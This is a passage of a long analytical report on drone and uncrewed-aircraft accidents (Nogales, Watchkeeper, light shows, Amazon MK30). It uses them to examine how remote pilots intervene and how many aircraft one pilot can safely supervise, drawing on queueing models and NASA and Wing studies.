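He saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains why he had so little information. The upper display on the second console did not show engine data, because camera operators do not use that data. The lower display listed the engine warning among several others, in no order of urgency. Every fault set off the same tone, and a technician in the station who heard it thought the aircraft had lost its satellite connection.

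The pilot concluded that the second console had frozen too, although recorded data later showed that it was working. He and the technician then switched off the ground transmitter to cut the link, expecting the aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet and follow its lost-link plan. It began the plan, but without engine power it could only glide. To save battery power, it had already shut down its satellite connection, a possible second link, and the transponder that shows controllers an aircraft's height. It sank below the ground antenna's line of sight and crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody.

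Cutting the link would have saved the Global Hawk at Grand Forks, but at Nogales it removed the pilot's only means of restarting the engine. Cutting the link is a sensible response to a frozen control station if the aircraft is working normally, and the Nogales pilot believed he was in that situation.

The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. Good evidence supports this. In July 2004 a US Coast Guard crew accidentally cut the fuel to an Altair, a very similar aircraft, while switching operating positions, and then restarted the engine. At Nogales, an instructor who came into the station shortly after the link went down saw that the controls were in the wrong positions.

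Customs and Border Protection had approved the pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor physically present, but the instructor was in a building across the ramp. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, whose console has no such lever, and 27 hours on the Predator B. An instructor beside him might have prevented the mistake or recognised it within the two minutes. More time alone might not have helped the pilot, because he was working on the wrong problem.

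He could also have left the aircraft alone for longer. Its autopilot was holding height, speed and heading, so the frozen console did not put it in immediate danger. The station's log listed 16 such freezes in under five months. He would probably have avoided the accident if he had responded more slowly and followed the checklist.

### Watchkeeper and the suppressed aborts

The British Army's Watchkeeper, a surveillance aircraft that weighs up to 500 kg, takes off and lands automatically. Its crew can order or abort a landing, and can also switch off the conditions that would make the software abort one by itself. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), a British military investigation, shows how this ability to switch them off contributed to a crash at Boscombe Down in southern England on 2 November 2015.

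Watchkeeper's software infers a touchdown rather than detecting it with a switch on the wheels, which its makers expected rough landing strips to damage. When the laser altimeters read less than 1 metre, the software starts checking for the combination of jolt and pitching that a landing produces. If the aircraft is not rolling along the ground within 2.8 seconds, the software aborts the landing and the aircraft climbs away.

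At Boscombe Down, the lasers reflected off cloud just below the aircraft.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:33:40 | The crew override the abort for ground proximity, as their reference cards advise in cloud |
| 15:38:05 | The lasers read under 1 metre at the start of the first approach |
| 15:38:08 | The software aborts the landing |
| 15:42:54 | The same false reading occurs on the second approach, and another abort follows within three seconds |
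| 15:45:40 | The crew select master override, which suppresses every automatic abort |
| 15:49:46 | On the third approach, the lasers read 0.34 and 0.94 metres at a height of 362 feet |
| 15:49:49.5 | The software records the aircraft as on the ground, at 325 feet |
| 15:50:46.5 | Just above the runway, the software lowers the nose to press the nosewheel down |
| 15:50:48 | The aircraft hits the ground, 35 degrees nose down |

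Each of the two automatic aborts had prevented this accident, but the crew could not easily see that. The caution on their screens, "Land status timeout", did not indicate that the software was checking for a touchdown while the aircraft was still several hundred feet up. They also briefly saw an "Air Jump" message, the system's term for a bounce after landing. After discussing the aborts with the officer who had authorised the flight, they selected master override so that the third approach could continue to landing.

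The crew's abort button still worked under master override, and any abort would have reset the software's record to "in the air". Pressing the button would have prevented the crash at any point in the 57 seconds between the software wrongly recording a landing and the nose dropping. After that, the crew had about a second and a half to act. The illustrative pilot with a median response of 10 seconds would almost always respond to an alert within 57 seconds, but no alert made it clear to the crew that the software had recorded a landing.

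Aborting the landing again would not have helped the aircraft land, because the cloud was still there. But the aircraft had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five, so the crew could have waited to try to find out what the messages meant. A long wait was also risky, because forecasters gave a 40% chance of fog after 5pm. Thales, the main contractor, recommended master override for cases where another go-around might endanger life, a description that does not easily fit an uncrewed aircraft with hours of fuel left.

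A similar crash had happened in October 2014, when a Watchkeeper with a civilian crew pitched into the ground at West Wales Airport after its system registered a landing during the final approach, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. In March 2015, seven months before the crash at Boscombe Down, Thales gave a presentation on the use of master override in the 2014 accident. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reports that, after the second crash, the head of the Defence Safety Authority wrote that flying with the flawed logic still carried "an undefined safety risk".

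In June 2018 the landing logic failed in the opposite way. The service inquiry into Watchkeeper 050 found that the aircraft had touched down at West Wales without registering the landing and had begun an automatic go-around. The crew cut the engine, and the aircraft crashed beyond the airfield. If they had not intervened, it would probably have climbed away to attempt another landing.

Two more Watchkeepers crashed in early 2017. Janes reports that the inquiries found problems with flight control and cold weather, and that a former head of the safety authority criticised the "disproportionate level of complexity" facing those who fly the aircraft. The crew at Boscombe Down had eleven specific overrides besides the master override. A known fault had swapped two of them, so that selecting one had the effect of the other, and a crew with this fault can follow the reference cards without knowing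 which protection they have removed.

### Two light shows

On 14 July 2023 a pilot in Melbourne launched 500 drones from a wharf in Docklands for a show over the harbour. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) gives the drones' wind limit as 15.6 knots. The pilot had measured 14 knots at ground level and told the copilot that they had no wind reading at the height of the show, but went ahead. The control station displayed the wind speed affecting the drones, but the pilot did not know this, and the software had no alert for wind above the limit.

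The first drones took off at about 18:30:25. Fifteen seconds later, the control station showed errors on 45 of them, and over the next 30 seconds another 78 drifted out of position. At 18:31:11 the swarm automatically set off over the water. At 18:31:43 the pilot sent a hold command without selecting any drones to receive it, then repeated it successfully five seconds later. Between 18:32:30 and 18:32:50 the station lost contact with almost 400 drones. In all, 427 ended up in the harbour.

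The second hold command reached every drone that was still connected, but it could do little good. The wind over the water was more than twice the published limit, and a drone cannot hold its position in a wind stronger than it can fly against, so the five seconds lost on the first attempt probably made little difference.

The pilot's best chance to intervene was in the 30 seconds between the first 45 errors and the swarm's move over the water. Landing then would have kept the drones out of the strongest wind, although some were already out of position and might have collided on the way down. The pilot would have had to recognise in that time that the errors had a common cause, and abandon the show. The ATSB found that workload had affected the pilot's ability to make decisions, and that the pilot was probably under pressure to perform. In the 50 minutes before launch, the pilot had repositioned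 the whole show with help from a colleague who was hard to reach, while answering the client's messages.

The pilot of a show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024 also let the flight continue, but for a different reason. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a hurried preparation. Some of the 500 drones did not accept their launch data, so the crew restarted the whole fleet shortly before the show and removed two drones. A file with the final flight paths never reached the drones, and the show was rotated 7 degrees. The layers rose unevenly, and some drones collided as they moved to form the first picture.

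The pilot of an Orlando drone show lost control of 43 drones, one of which hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). The pilot told investigators that intervening could have created additional hazards. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, he considered the steps needed to pause the show, the recovery of the airborne drones and their flight paths, and judged it safest to let the rest finish. The NTSB published its final report in September 2026.

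That decision probably made no difference to the boy. The drone hit him less than a minute after take-off, at about 45 mph. The show was 59 feet out of place, which brought it closer to the spectators, and a drone at that speed covers that distance in 0.9 seconds. The pilot could have helped the boy only by finding the errors before launch or by stopping the show between the uneven take-off and the first collisions. The pilot later said that "another 5–10 minutes of pushback" and another run through the checklist might have made the difference. The FAA suspended a remote pilot's licence over safety violations at the show.

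His decision looks reasonable for the other 455 or so drones. They completed the show and landed without further incident, though this does not prove that pausing would have gone worse.

Whether it is safe to carry on depends largely on whether the cause of the failures is still acting. In Orlando, the drones that survived the first collisions had light winds and enough room to finish. In Melbourne, the strong wind affected every drone for as long as it flew. A pilot who sees dozens of errors appear at once has only seconds to tell these cases apart, and cannot do so from the error count alone.

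### Motors that stop in the air

Two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed at its test site in Pendleton, Oregon, in December 2024. Bloomberg reported in May 2025, citing NTSB documents, that their lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, had given false readings in light rain after a software update. The software registered a landing and stopped the motors while the drones were still around 200 feet up. Bloomberg also reported that the MK30 lacked the contact switches that confirmed touchdown on an earlier Amazon model. Amazon disputed that this change had caused the crashes.

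The fault closely resembles Watchkeeper's because water droplets in the air produced a false height reading in both cases. Watchkeeper flew on for 57 seconds before its software acted on the falsely detected landing, but the MK30's software cut the power immediately. An object falling from 200 feet reaches the ground in about 3.5 seconds. In the illustrative distribution, only about 2% of pilots enter a command that quickly, and a command to hold, return or land cannot help a drone without thrust. As at West Bridgford, the pilot had no realistic chance of preventing the fall.

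The two drones crashed within minutes of each other. If the second was still on the ground when the first crashed, someone could have stopped it from taking off.

### Seven minutes at Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones on delivery flights in Tolleson, Arizona, hit the same crane. Amazon's ground crew had scanned the area from rooftops at about 06:58 and found no obstacles. The crane had arrived at a building site at 05:30, but its operator did not raise it until between 07:30 and 08:00, after the scan. The crew scanned twice a day, and the next scan was due around midday, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The crane operator estimated the boom's height at about 197 feet, and the drones' planned route was at about 200 feet.

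Flight data from the first drone stopped at 09:49:03, according to NTSB Reports, an independent site that reproduces the board's records. The second drone left the delivery centre 7 minutes and 22 seconds later, at 09:56:25. According to the same site, contact with it was lost at 09:58:08, 1 minute and 43 seconds after takeoff.

The first drone's pilot could have acted only if something had detected the crane. The interval before the second drone took off was about eleven times the slowest average response time in the traffic experiments. A command to stop further launches, the main intervention that Wing's pilots used in simulation, would have been enough to keep it on the ground.

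The NTSB's account does not cover what the remote pilot saw or did in those seven minutes. The control station may have shown only a lost link, which looks the same from the ground whether a radio has failed or a drone has hit a crane. The pilot may have known about the crash but had no procedure for stopping other flights, or a different pilot may have been responsible for the second drone. Each explanation would reveal a different weakness, and nobody can tell which applies without the control station's records.

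The crane operator felt the first impact and was still assessing it when the second drone hit. He knew about the obstacle before Amazon's pilot could have, but the record mentions no way for him to warn Amazon. If Amazon had stopped launches on the route whenever a drone unexpectedly lost contact, the second drone would have stayed on the ground. Such a rule would also delay deliveries after many harmless losses of contact.

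### What the older military records can still tell

Two analyses of US military accidents are often cited as evidence about remote pilots. In *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (2004), Williams reviewed Army, Navy and Air Force records and found that human factors contributed to between 21% and 68% of accidents, depending on the type of aircraft. For most types, electrical and mechanical failures were a more common cause than human error. Tvaryanas and two co-authors reported in 2006 that human factors in operating the aircraft had contributed to about 60% of 221 mishaps over ten years.

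Many of the accidents in Williams's data happened during landing. An external pilot stood near the runway and flew the Army's Hunter or the Navy's Pioneer by hand while watching it. When an aircraft flies towards the pilot, a command to turn right makes it move to the pilot's left, so pilots can easily steer the wrong way under pressure.

Automatic landing has since removed much of this work. Software flew the final pull-up before touchdown for Watchkeeper's crew at Boscombe Down, so they could not misjudge it. They had to decide which of the software's protections to switch off, which takes a different skill. The older percentages also describe fleets in which each aircraft had its own crew, so they are weak evidence about one pilot supervising 30 delivery drones.

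A more lasting result is Williams's judgement that an analysis of the control interfaces and procedures could have predicted many of the accidents. The crash at Nogales two years later fits this well, because anyone comparing the two consoles on the ground could have seen that the camera lever's usual position on one was the position that stopped the engine on the other.

### Rescues that leave few records

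The 60% of mishaps that involved a human factor leave out every flight that a pilot saved, so the figure does not show that remote pilots make flying more dangerous. Investigators usually begin with damage or an injury. If a pilot notices a fault, brings the aircraft back and records the fault in a maintenance log, investigators often have nothing to publish.

Some rescues are reported. In December 2020 both engines of a Tekever AR5 stopped while it was circling near Lydd airport in Kent, waiting to land. An external pilot took control and landed it without further incident, according to the AAIB. Conditions favoured hand flying because the aircraft was in sight and close to a runway. The Coast Guard crew's successful engine restart in 2004 is recorded in a footnote to the NTSB's letter about Nogales, and would be harder to find if the later crash there had not led to that letter.

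Selective reporting can make pilots' interventions look much less successful than they are. Suppose that pilots intervene in 1,000 failures and save the aircraft in 900 of them. If investigators publish reports on 80 of the 100 crashes and 9 of the 900 rescues, the pilot will have saved the aircraft in about 10% of the published cases, compared with 90% of all cases.

The bias can also make pilots look more effective than they were. In some apparent rescues, the automation would have dealt with the problem itself, but the pilot and the company may still count them as successes. An unnecessary intervention that does no damage is even less likely to appear in a public report than a genuine rescue.

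Published reports also differ in how much they cover. The NTSB reconstructed the Nogales crew's actions to the second, but its account of Tolleson leaves out the remote pilot. It chose not to investigate the MK30's landing in Waco. Accident reports can therefore show how an intervention can fail, but not how often interventions succeed. Measuring the success rate would require a company's own records of every failure and command, including those from flights that ended normally.

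### Crashes per flight

In November 2026 an MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away from a delivery in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. Mint reports that the drone lost a propeller and crashed onto a neighbour's garage, injuring nobody. A witness described it struggling to fly after the impact, so a remote pilot would have had seconds at most. The FAA opened an investigation, and Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that the NTSB is investigating too.

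The drone in Waco had also hit a cable, almost exactly a year earlier. Two such accidents a year apart could mean the risk has grown, fallen or stayed the same, depending on how many flights Amazon made in each period. The company told reporters that its drones now fly nearly 6,000 times a day. If the Michigan crash were the only one in 30 days at that volume, the rate would be about one in 180,000 flights.

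One crash in 180,000 flights is too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. The usual 95% interval for one observed event is 0.025 to 5.6 expected events, or between one crash in about 7 million flights and one in about 32,000.

The daily figure of 6,000 also doesn't hold for the whole year. Amazon says it delivered "hundreds of thousands" of packages in 2026 before the crash. Even a million deliveries by mid-November would average only about 3,100 a day, so the volume must have grown during the year. Multiplying 6,000 by the number of days would overestimate the flights and underestimate the crash rate, unless many flights were not deliveries.

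The choice of unit also matters, because a record that looks very good per flight can look rather ordinary per hour. If we assume that each flight lasts ten minutes, 180,000 flights add up to 30,000 hours. One crash in that time is a rate of 3.3 per 100,000 hours, close to the US Air Force's 2015 loss rate of 4.0 for its MQ-9s. Neither the per-flight nor the per-hour rate reflects the difference in harm between a falling delivery drone and a falling MQ-9.

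A crash rate also does not show whether the pilot contributed to safety. An aircraft that rarely fails could crash only once in 180,000 flights even if its pilot never prevented an accident. To assess the pilot, an investigator needs to use the number of failures in which an intervention could have prevented harm as the denominator. Amazon's published flight volume does not provide that number.

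## Deciding how many aircraft one pilot can supervise

How many aircraft one pilot can supervise depends on how often each aircraft needs the pilot. Amazon's published flight volume doesn't include that figure. Zipline lists an approval for 100 aircraft per pilot, whereas Wisk and NASA gave each supervisor three. Both numbers could be reasonable, because a delivery drone may need far less from its pilot than an air taxi that has to answer air traffic controllers. To judge a ratio, an assessor needs to know how the company derived it and what happens when several aircraft need help at once.

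### Neglect time and fan-out

The best-known derivation comes from research on robots. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah, described a robot's need for attention with two quantities. Neglect time is how long the robot does well unattended. Interaction time is how long a person then takes to get it working well again. The person can look after other robots during the first one's neglect time, so the number that one person can manage, called the fan-out, is

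neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of ten, because while it runs, the person can help nine other robots for a minute each.

At that number the person never rests, and each robot has to need help at exactly the moment the person finishes with the last one. Real requests come at irregular times, so some have to wait. Cummings and colleagues therefore added the waiting time to the formula:

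neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An aircraft may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. When Cummings and a co-author corrected for these waits in a simulation of several uncrewed aircraft, the predicted number that one operator could supervise fell by up to 67%. Most of the delay occurred because operators had lost track of the situation. Even under management by exception, which should keep queues short, the number fell by 36%.

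### Twenty aircraft and one storm

Suppose one pilot supervises 20 delivery drones. Each drone needs help once every ten hours on average, and each request takes the pilot two minutes. The fleet produces two requests an hour, which keep the pilot busy for about four minutes. If the requests come at random, one in 15 arrives while the pilot is busy, and the average wait across all requests is about four seconds.

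Each drone has a neglect time of ten hours, or 600 minutes. The fan-out is 600 ÷ 2 + 1, or 301 aircraft, so having one pilot supervise a fleet of 20 looks extremely cautious.

Then a storm reaches all 20 drones at once.

| | Ordinary hour | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 2, at different times | 20, all at once |
| Work for the pilot | 4 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Average wait | About 4 seconds | 19 minutes |
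| Wait for the last drone | Usually none | 38 minutes |

A delivery flight may last less than 20 minutes, so many of these drones would have landed or crashed before the pilot reached them.

Correcting the formula for waiting does not solve the problem. With the storm's average wait of 19 minutes, it gives 600 ÷ (2 + 19) + 1, or about 29 aircraft, which still allows a fleet of 20. Fan-out measures how many robots a person can keep productive. A ground robot that needs help can often stand still until someone comes, so waiting only delays its work, but a drone in a storm keeps using its battery while it waits.

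The storm's workload also barely shows in a long-run average. If a storm comes every 100 hours, it adds 40 minutes to the 400 minutes of work the pilot would otherwise have, which raises the average load from 4 to 4.4 minutes an hour.

The limit on the ratio therefore comes from common-cause failures. If the pilot has to finish helping each drone within ten minutes, the number that the pilot can save is

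time available ÷ interaction time = 10 ÷ 2 = 5

To save all 20 drones, the company would have to cut the interaction time to 30 seconds or make sure no more than five drones need individual help.

A command to the whole fleet could achieve the latter. If the pilot can order every drone to land at its nearest prepared site in 15 seconds, it hardly matters whether there are 5 or 50, as long as the order suits them all. At the Melbourne light show, the pilot's second hold command reached every drone that was still connected, but holding did not help in that wind.

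A company can also spread one pilot's aircraft across several cities, so that a storm affects only some of the aircraft. A software fault or a frozen control station would still affect all of them. Passing aircraft to a colleague helps only if the colleague is not busy with the same storm.

### Radio calls as a queue

Some work grows steadily with the number of aircraft even when nothing goes wrong. Saephan and Sadler, in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, modelled one pilot handling the radio calls for air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. A northbound flight needs seven calls, such as requests to depart or to cross an airport's airspace.

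The call times came from an earlier NASA experiment in which 12 licensed pilots managed four or twelve simulated air taxis. Saephan and Sadler calculated from 1,075 exchanges that a call took 14.6 seconds on average with four aircraft and 13.6 seconds with twelve. They then simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each number of aircraft from four to twelve.

| Aircraft | Share of time spent on calls | Average wait before a call | Chance that a call can start at once |
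|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 s | 72% |
| 6 | 42% | 10 s | 58% |
| 8 | 55% | 17 s | 45% |
| 10 | 68% | 30 s | 32% |
| 12 | 80% | 56 s | 20% |

When a pilot supervises twelve aircraft instead of four, the number of calls triples but the average wait grows almost tenfold, because a new call is increasingly likely to come due while the pilot is still handling another. In one simulated period with twelve aircraft, the pilot worked through calls for 11 minutes and 30 seconds without a break.

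The waits in the table come from a standard queueing formula in which the standard deviation of call length equals the average. The measured calls varied less. With twelve aircraft, they averaged 13.6 seconds with a standard deviation of 4.9. Accounting for this reduces the average wait from 56 seconds to about 32.

The simulation also assumes that the pilot switches between aircraft instantly, which makes the job look easier than it is. If each switch took three seconds and calls kept arriving at the same rate, a pilot with twelve aircraft would be busy 98% of the time instead of 80%, with almost no time left for anything except the radio.

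Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which operators performed worse when they were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. Supervising six to ten air taxis keeps a pilot between those limits, although Saephan and Sadler caution that the limits may not apply to this kind of work.

The lower limit is a problem for delivery fleets. The pilot with 20 drones is busy about 7% of the time on an ordinary day and would need 120 drones to reach 40%. A storm affecting all 120 would create four hours of work. More aircraft might keep a bored pilot alert, but they would also make a common-cause failure much harder to manage.

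### One, three or five large aircraft

NASA has also tested how well pilots steer several aircraft away from other traffic. *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, describes a test in which 15 active-duty pilots each flew three 40-minute simulations, one with a single aircraft, one with three and one with five, all large aircraft modelled on the MQ-9. The pilots sent the aircraft to circle over assigned areas, coordinated changes with a controller and faced six scripted conflicts in each simulation.

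The map showed traffic alerts for only one selected aircraft at a time. A pilot who heard an alert for another aircraft could see that aircraft's status on a small panel, but had to select it before steering it. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018), a set of slides on the same experiment, also reports workload ratings and how long pilots took to answer chat messages.

| Average or count | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
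|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in which the pilot lost well clear | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time to first command after an alert | 12 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Surveillance tasks completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Tasks completed per aircraft | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Time spent circling after a task was finished | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Time to answer a chat message | 44 s | 69 s | 81 s |
| Pilots' rating of their workload | 32 | 66 | 76 |

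When only one conflict occurred at a time, the number of aircraft had no significant effect on how quickly pilots responded. Two simultaneous conflicts slowed them considerably. Pilots usually dealt with the selected aircraft first, after about 17 seconds. They reached the other after about 30 seconds when supervising three aircraft and about 28 seconds when supervising five. Some noticed the second conflict only when it escalated from a caution to a warning and triggered another sound.

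A caution comes about 55 seconds before the aircraft is due to lose well clear. If every further conflict added another 12 seconds, the fourth aircraft would receive its command with about two seconds left. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment included at most two conflicts at once, but the queue has the same cause as the one in the storm.

Performance suffered most on tasks that had no alert. With five aircraft, pilots left each one circling for an average of three and a half minutes after it had finished a task of four or five minutes. They also took longer to send aircraft back on course after avoiding traffic, because they had turned to another aircraft. A pilot supervising several aircraft may therefore respond well to alarms but miss a failure that triggers no alarm.

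The pilots thought three aircraft was about the most they could comfortably manage, and one called five "definitely the workload max". About 70% said they would accept automatic avoidance of threats that required immediate action.

Rorie and colleagues excluded one of the 16 pilots (about 6%) from the results as an extreme outlier for slow responses and frequent losses of well clear. Excluding an outlier can give a better estimate of how a typical pilot performs, but a safety assessment has to include the slowest pilots too.

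### From four aircraft to ten

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia studied this question through the design of the control station. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, by Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, describes flights in which one operator controlled two aircraft, one real and one simulated. Because the operator and crew were researchers, the flights produced design lessons but no performance measurements. Even with two aircraft, pop-up alerts got in the way when the operator switched between them, and the station gave too little information about the aircraft that was not selected.

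Aerospace America reports that, in later work in the same programme, operators who looked at static mock-ups of a station for ten aircraft expected monitoring that many to leave them much less attention for the rest of the station. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface.

Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the presentation, took this to mean that more than four aircraft would be problematic. The mock-ups only weakly support such a firm limit, because operators were giving opinions about still pictures. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the number depends on what the operator has to do, and that the results may not apply to every kind of drone operation.

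### Seventy-six delivery drones

The study by Oregon State University and Wing tested much higher ratios and found that the number of drones had almost no effect. Adams and colleagues had six Wing pilots each supervise two simulated hours of deliveries on the same day. In the first hour, the target was 25 to 30 drones in the air, and half the pilots had 10 launch sites while the other half had 24. In the second hour, every pilot had 24 sites and a target of 80 to 100 drones. The simulator fell short of this higher target in the study's second week, for reasons the researchers could not find, and the average over both weeks was 76 drones.

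Each hour included three quiet periods, one period with one crewed aircraft nearby and one with two. In the last ten minutes, the weather became too bad for flying. The pilots wore sensors that recorded their heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. An algorithm converted the readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counts as overload.

| Launch sites | Average number of drones in the air | Average workload score |
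|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 28.5 |
| 24 | 31 | 29.4 |
| 24 | 76 | 29.2 |

Adams and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload, but when two crewed aircraft appeared, having more drones raised workload by a small, statistically significant amount.

The study tested whether pilots could supervise the fleet and pause new departures, not whether they could rescue a failing aircraft. Wing's pilots can also order a drone to land immediately, but the researchers excluded that command and scripted no onboard failures. They designed the encounters with crewed aircraft not to require a pause in operations, so pilots needed to intervene only when the weather changed.

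Pilots handled the change in weather less well than their overall scores suggest. The researchers periodically asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status. After the weather turned, they counted an answer as correct only if the pilot had already paused operations. In the first hour, four of the six pilots answered incorrectly more than two minutes after the change, and three were still wrong more than five minutes after it. These pilots were supervising only about 30 drones. The overall scores stayed above 92% because most questions came when nothing needed to change.

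Most pilots did better with 76 drones, but they had already seen the weather change once. Adams and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning. Because every pilot did the busier hour second, learning could also have hidden any harm from the extra drones. Giving half the pilots the busier hour first would have helped separate the two effects.

With only six pilots, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the workloads were equal. If the change in workload from the first hour to the second varied between pilots with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for the average change would extend about 5 points in either direction. The study could then easily miss a rise of a few points. To show that workloads are equal, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would be harmless, then show that the interval lies within that margin.

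A rise of 5 points would still leave the average far below 60, so the study is fairly reassuring about workload in routine conditions. It provides much less evidence about rare lapses. Even if all six pilots had rescued a failing drone, the true failure rate could plausibly have been as high as 39%.

Wing provided the pilots, the simulator, the interface and the training facility, and its staff triggered the encounters with crewed aircraft. The researchers would have struggled to test the real interface without Wing, but the company benefits commercially if each pilot can supervise many aircraft. Adams and colleagues started from the hypothesis that the number of aircraft would not affect performance, and concluded that their results "debunk" the traditional theory. That conclusion is too strong for a study of six pilots who faced no failing aircraft.

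The researchers planned a second phase to vary factors they expected to matter more, including the area's size, drone density and geographical diversity. For instance, a pilot might need longer to understand a problem over unfamiliar terrain, even with the same number of drones.

### What workload models assume

*Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a report for the FAA by the university research alliance ASSURE, addresses the same question with a computer model. The researchers first reviewed about 100 publications and found no field studies of missions like those companies envisage. They also found too little data on fleets of more than 10 to 15 aircraft to build a suitable workload model.

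They therefore had to assume how workload grows. Their modelling software normally adds the same amount for every aircraft. The researchers considered this unrealistic for a supervisor who mainly scans a screen, and chose a logarithmic function, which rises more and more slowly. Adams and Sanchez, who worked on both projects, used the same approach in the Wing study, where the function was

w = a(1 + r ln n)

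Here w is the workload, a is the workload from one drone, n is the number of drones, and r sets how fast workload grows as drones are added. With the study's value of 0.5 for r, going from 30 drones to 76 increases workload by 17%. If each drone added the same amount of work, the increase would be 153%.

ASSURE simulated 8,875 runs of normal delivery operations, with up to 100 drones per supervisor. The maximum number of drones and the number launched together often affected workload the most, but most effects were small or absent. This is partly because the simulation assumed that search time grows logarithmically with the number of drones. In laboratory searches for an inconspicuous item, the time often grows in proportion to the number of items shown, so the assumption is more plausible for a display that highlights the drone in trouble.

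In the Wing study, the model predicted a workload of 78 for the lighter hour and 92 for the busier one, both well into overload, but the sensors measured about 29 for each. Adams and colleagues attribute the difference to the limitations of the modelling tool and the lack of accurate models for this kind of work. A model that overestimates routine workload by a factor of about three is a poor basis for setting a pilot-to-aircraft ratio, even if it errs on the side of caution.

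### The dispute over ratios

Adams and colleagues think that many organisations put too much weight on the number of aircraft per pilot. Wing's drones can respond to unexpected events quickly and predictably without a person, so an extra drone may add almost nothing to the pilot's work. In their view, the pilot's tasks and the information on the display predict performance better than the ratio does. According to Saephan and Sadler, a NASA working group on multi-vehicle operations similarly suggested that workload depends on the number of exceptions that require a person, rather than the number of aircraft.

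Some evidence suggests that the ratio is important. In the NASA simulation, workload ratings were twice as high with three aircraft as with one. The pilots had to navigate every aircraft themselves, so each one added work. The Langley operators expected that monitoring ten aircraft would stretch their attention. A limit on numbers is also practical, since an inspector can count the aircraft in the air much more easily than predict the exceptions.

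The pilot's communication duties explain much of the disagreement. In the air taxi experiment behind the queueing analysis, workload ratings neared the top of the scale when pilots handled the calls for twelve aircraft. Wing's pilots supervised six times as many drones and rated their workload as low, but they had no calls to make. The researchers had even removed the pilots' usual conversations with staff at the launch sites.

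This suggests that communication duties affect workload more than the number of aircraft does. The comparison is indirect, because the two experiments used different pilots and rating scales. The air taxi experiment alone cannot separate the two effects, because the number of calls rose with the number of aircraft. Replacing speech with digital messages made no significant difference to workload in that experiment, so a company cannot assume that reducing spoken radio traffic will let its pilots supervise more aircraft.

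The ratio of three aircraft per supervisor in the Wisk and NASA simulation seems less modest given that the supervisor also had to talk to controllers. A ratio measured in one kind of operation is therefore a poor guide to another.

Adams and colleagues are probably right that the number of aircraft a pilot supervises is a poor predictor of workload on an ordinary day. But that number determines how many aircraft can be in trouble at once when a single cause, such as a storm, affects them all. A drone that needs two minutes of help once every ten hours adds an average of 12 seconds of work per hour, but it adds the full two minutes during a storm in which every drone needs help. Better automation can reduce both figures, but only for hazards its designers prepared it to handle.

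### Deriving a limit from the failures

A company can derive a ratio by listing the events that could affect several aircraft at once. For each event, it estimates the time available, how long the pilot takes to notice and understand the event, and how long each aircraft then needs. The number of aircraft that the pilot can help is

(time available − time to notice and understand) ÷ interaction time

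The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Event | Time available | Time to notice and understand | Interaction time per aircraft | Aircraft the pilot can help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm; pilot plans each diversion | 10 min | 2 min | 2 min | 4 |
| Storm; software proposes each diversion and the pilot approves it | 10 min | 2 min | 20 s | 24 |
| Storm; pilot notices late and plans each diversion | 10 min | 5 min | 2 min | 2 |
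| Landing site closes; pilot sends each aircraft elsewhere | 6 min | 1 min | 30 s | 10 |
| Software fault stops the motors | Seconds | Longer than the time available | None possible | 0 |

Noticing the storm late halves the number of aircraft that the pilot can help. A five-minute delay is realistic, since three of Wing's six pilots had apparently not reacted to bad weather after five minutes in their first simulated hour. A company that assumes a two-minute delay should support that assumption with measurements from its own pilots, including the slow ones.

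Approving prepared diversions raises the number of aircraft from 4 to 24, but a pilot who approves 24 diversions in eight minutes has only 20 seconds to check each one. The calculation is valid only if the proposals are good enough that a quick check is sufficient.

Among the events a pilot can influence, the one with the lowest result limits how many aircraft may need individual help at once. A company can assign a pilot more aircraft than that only if automation or a command to the whole fleet will handle the rest. The zero in the last row does not set the ratio, because a pilot with only one aircraft could not prevent that failure either. Protection against it has to be automatic however many aircraft the pilot supervises.

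The limit can also change from day to day. A company might allow 24 aircraft per pilot in settled weather and 4 when forecasters expect storms. It would have to reduce the number of aircraft in the air before the storm arrives.

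## Designing alerts, controls, handovers and training for intervention

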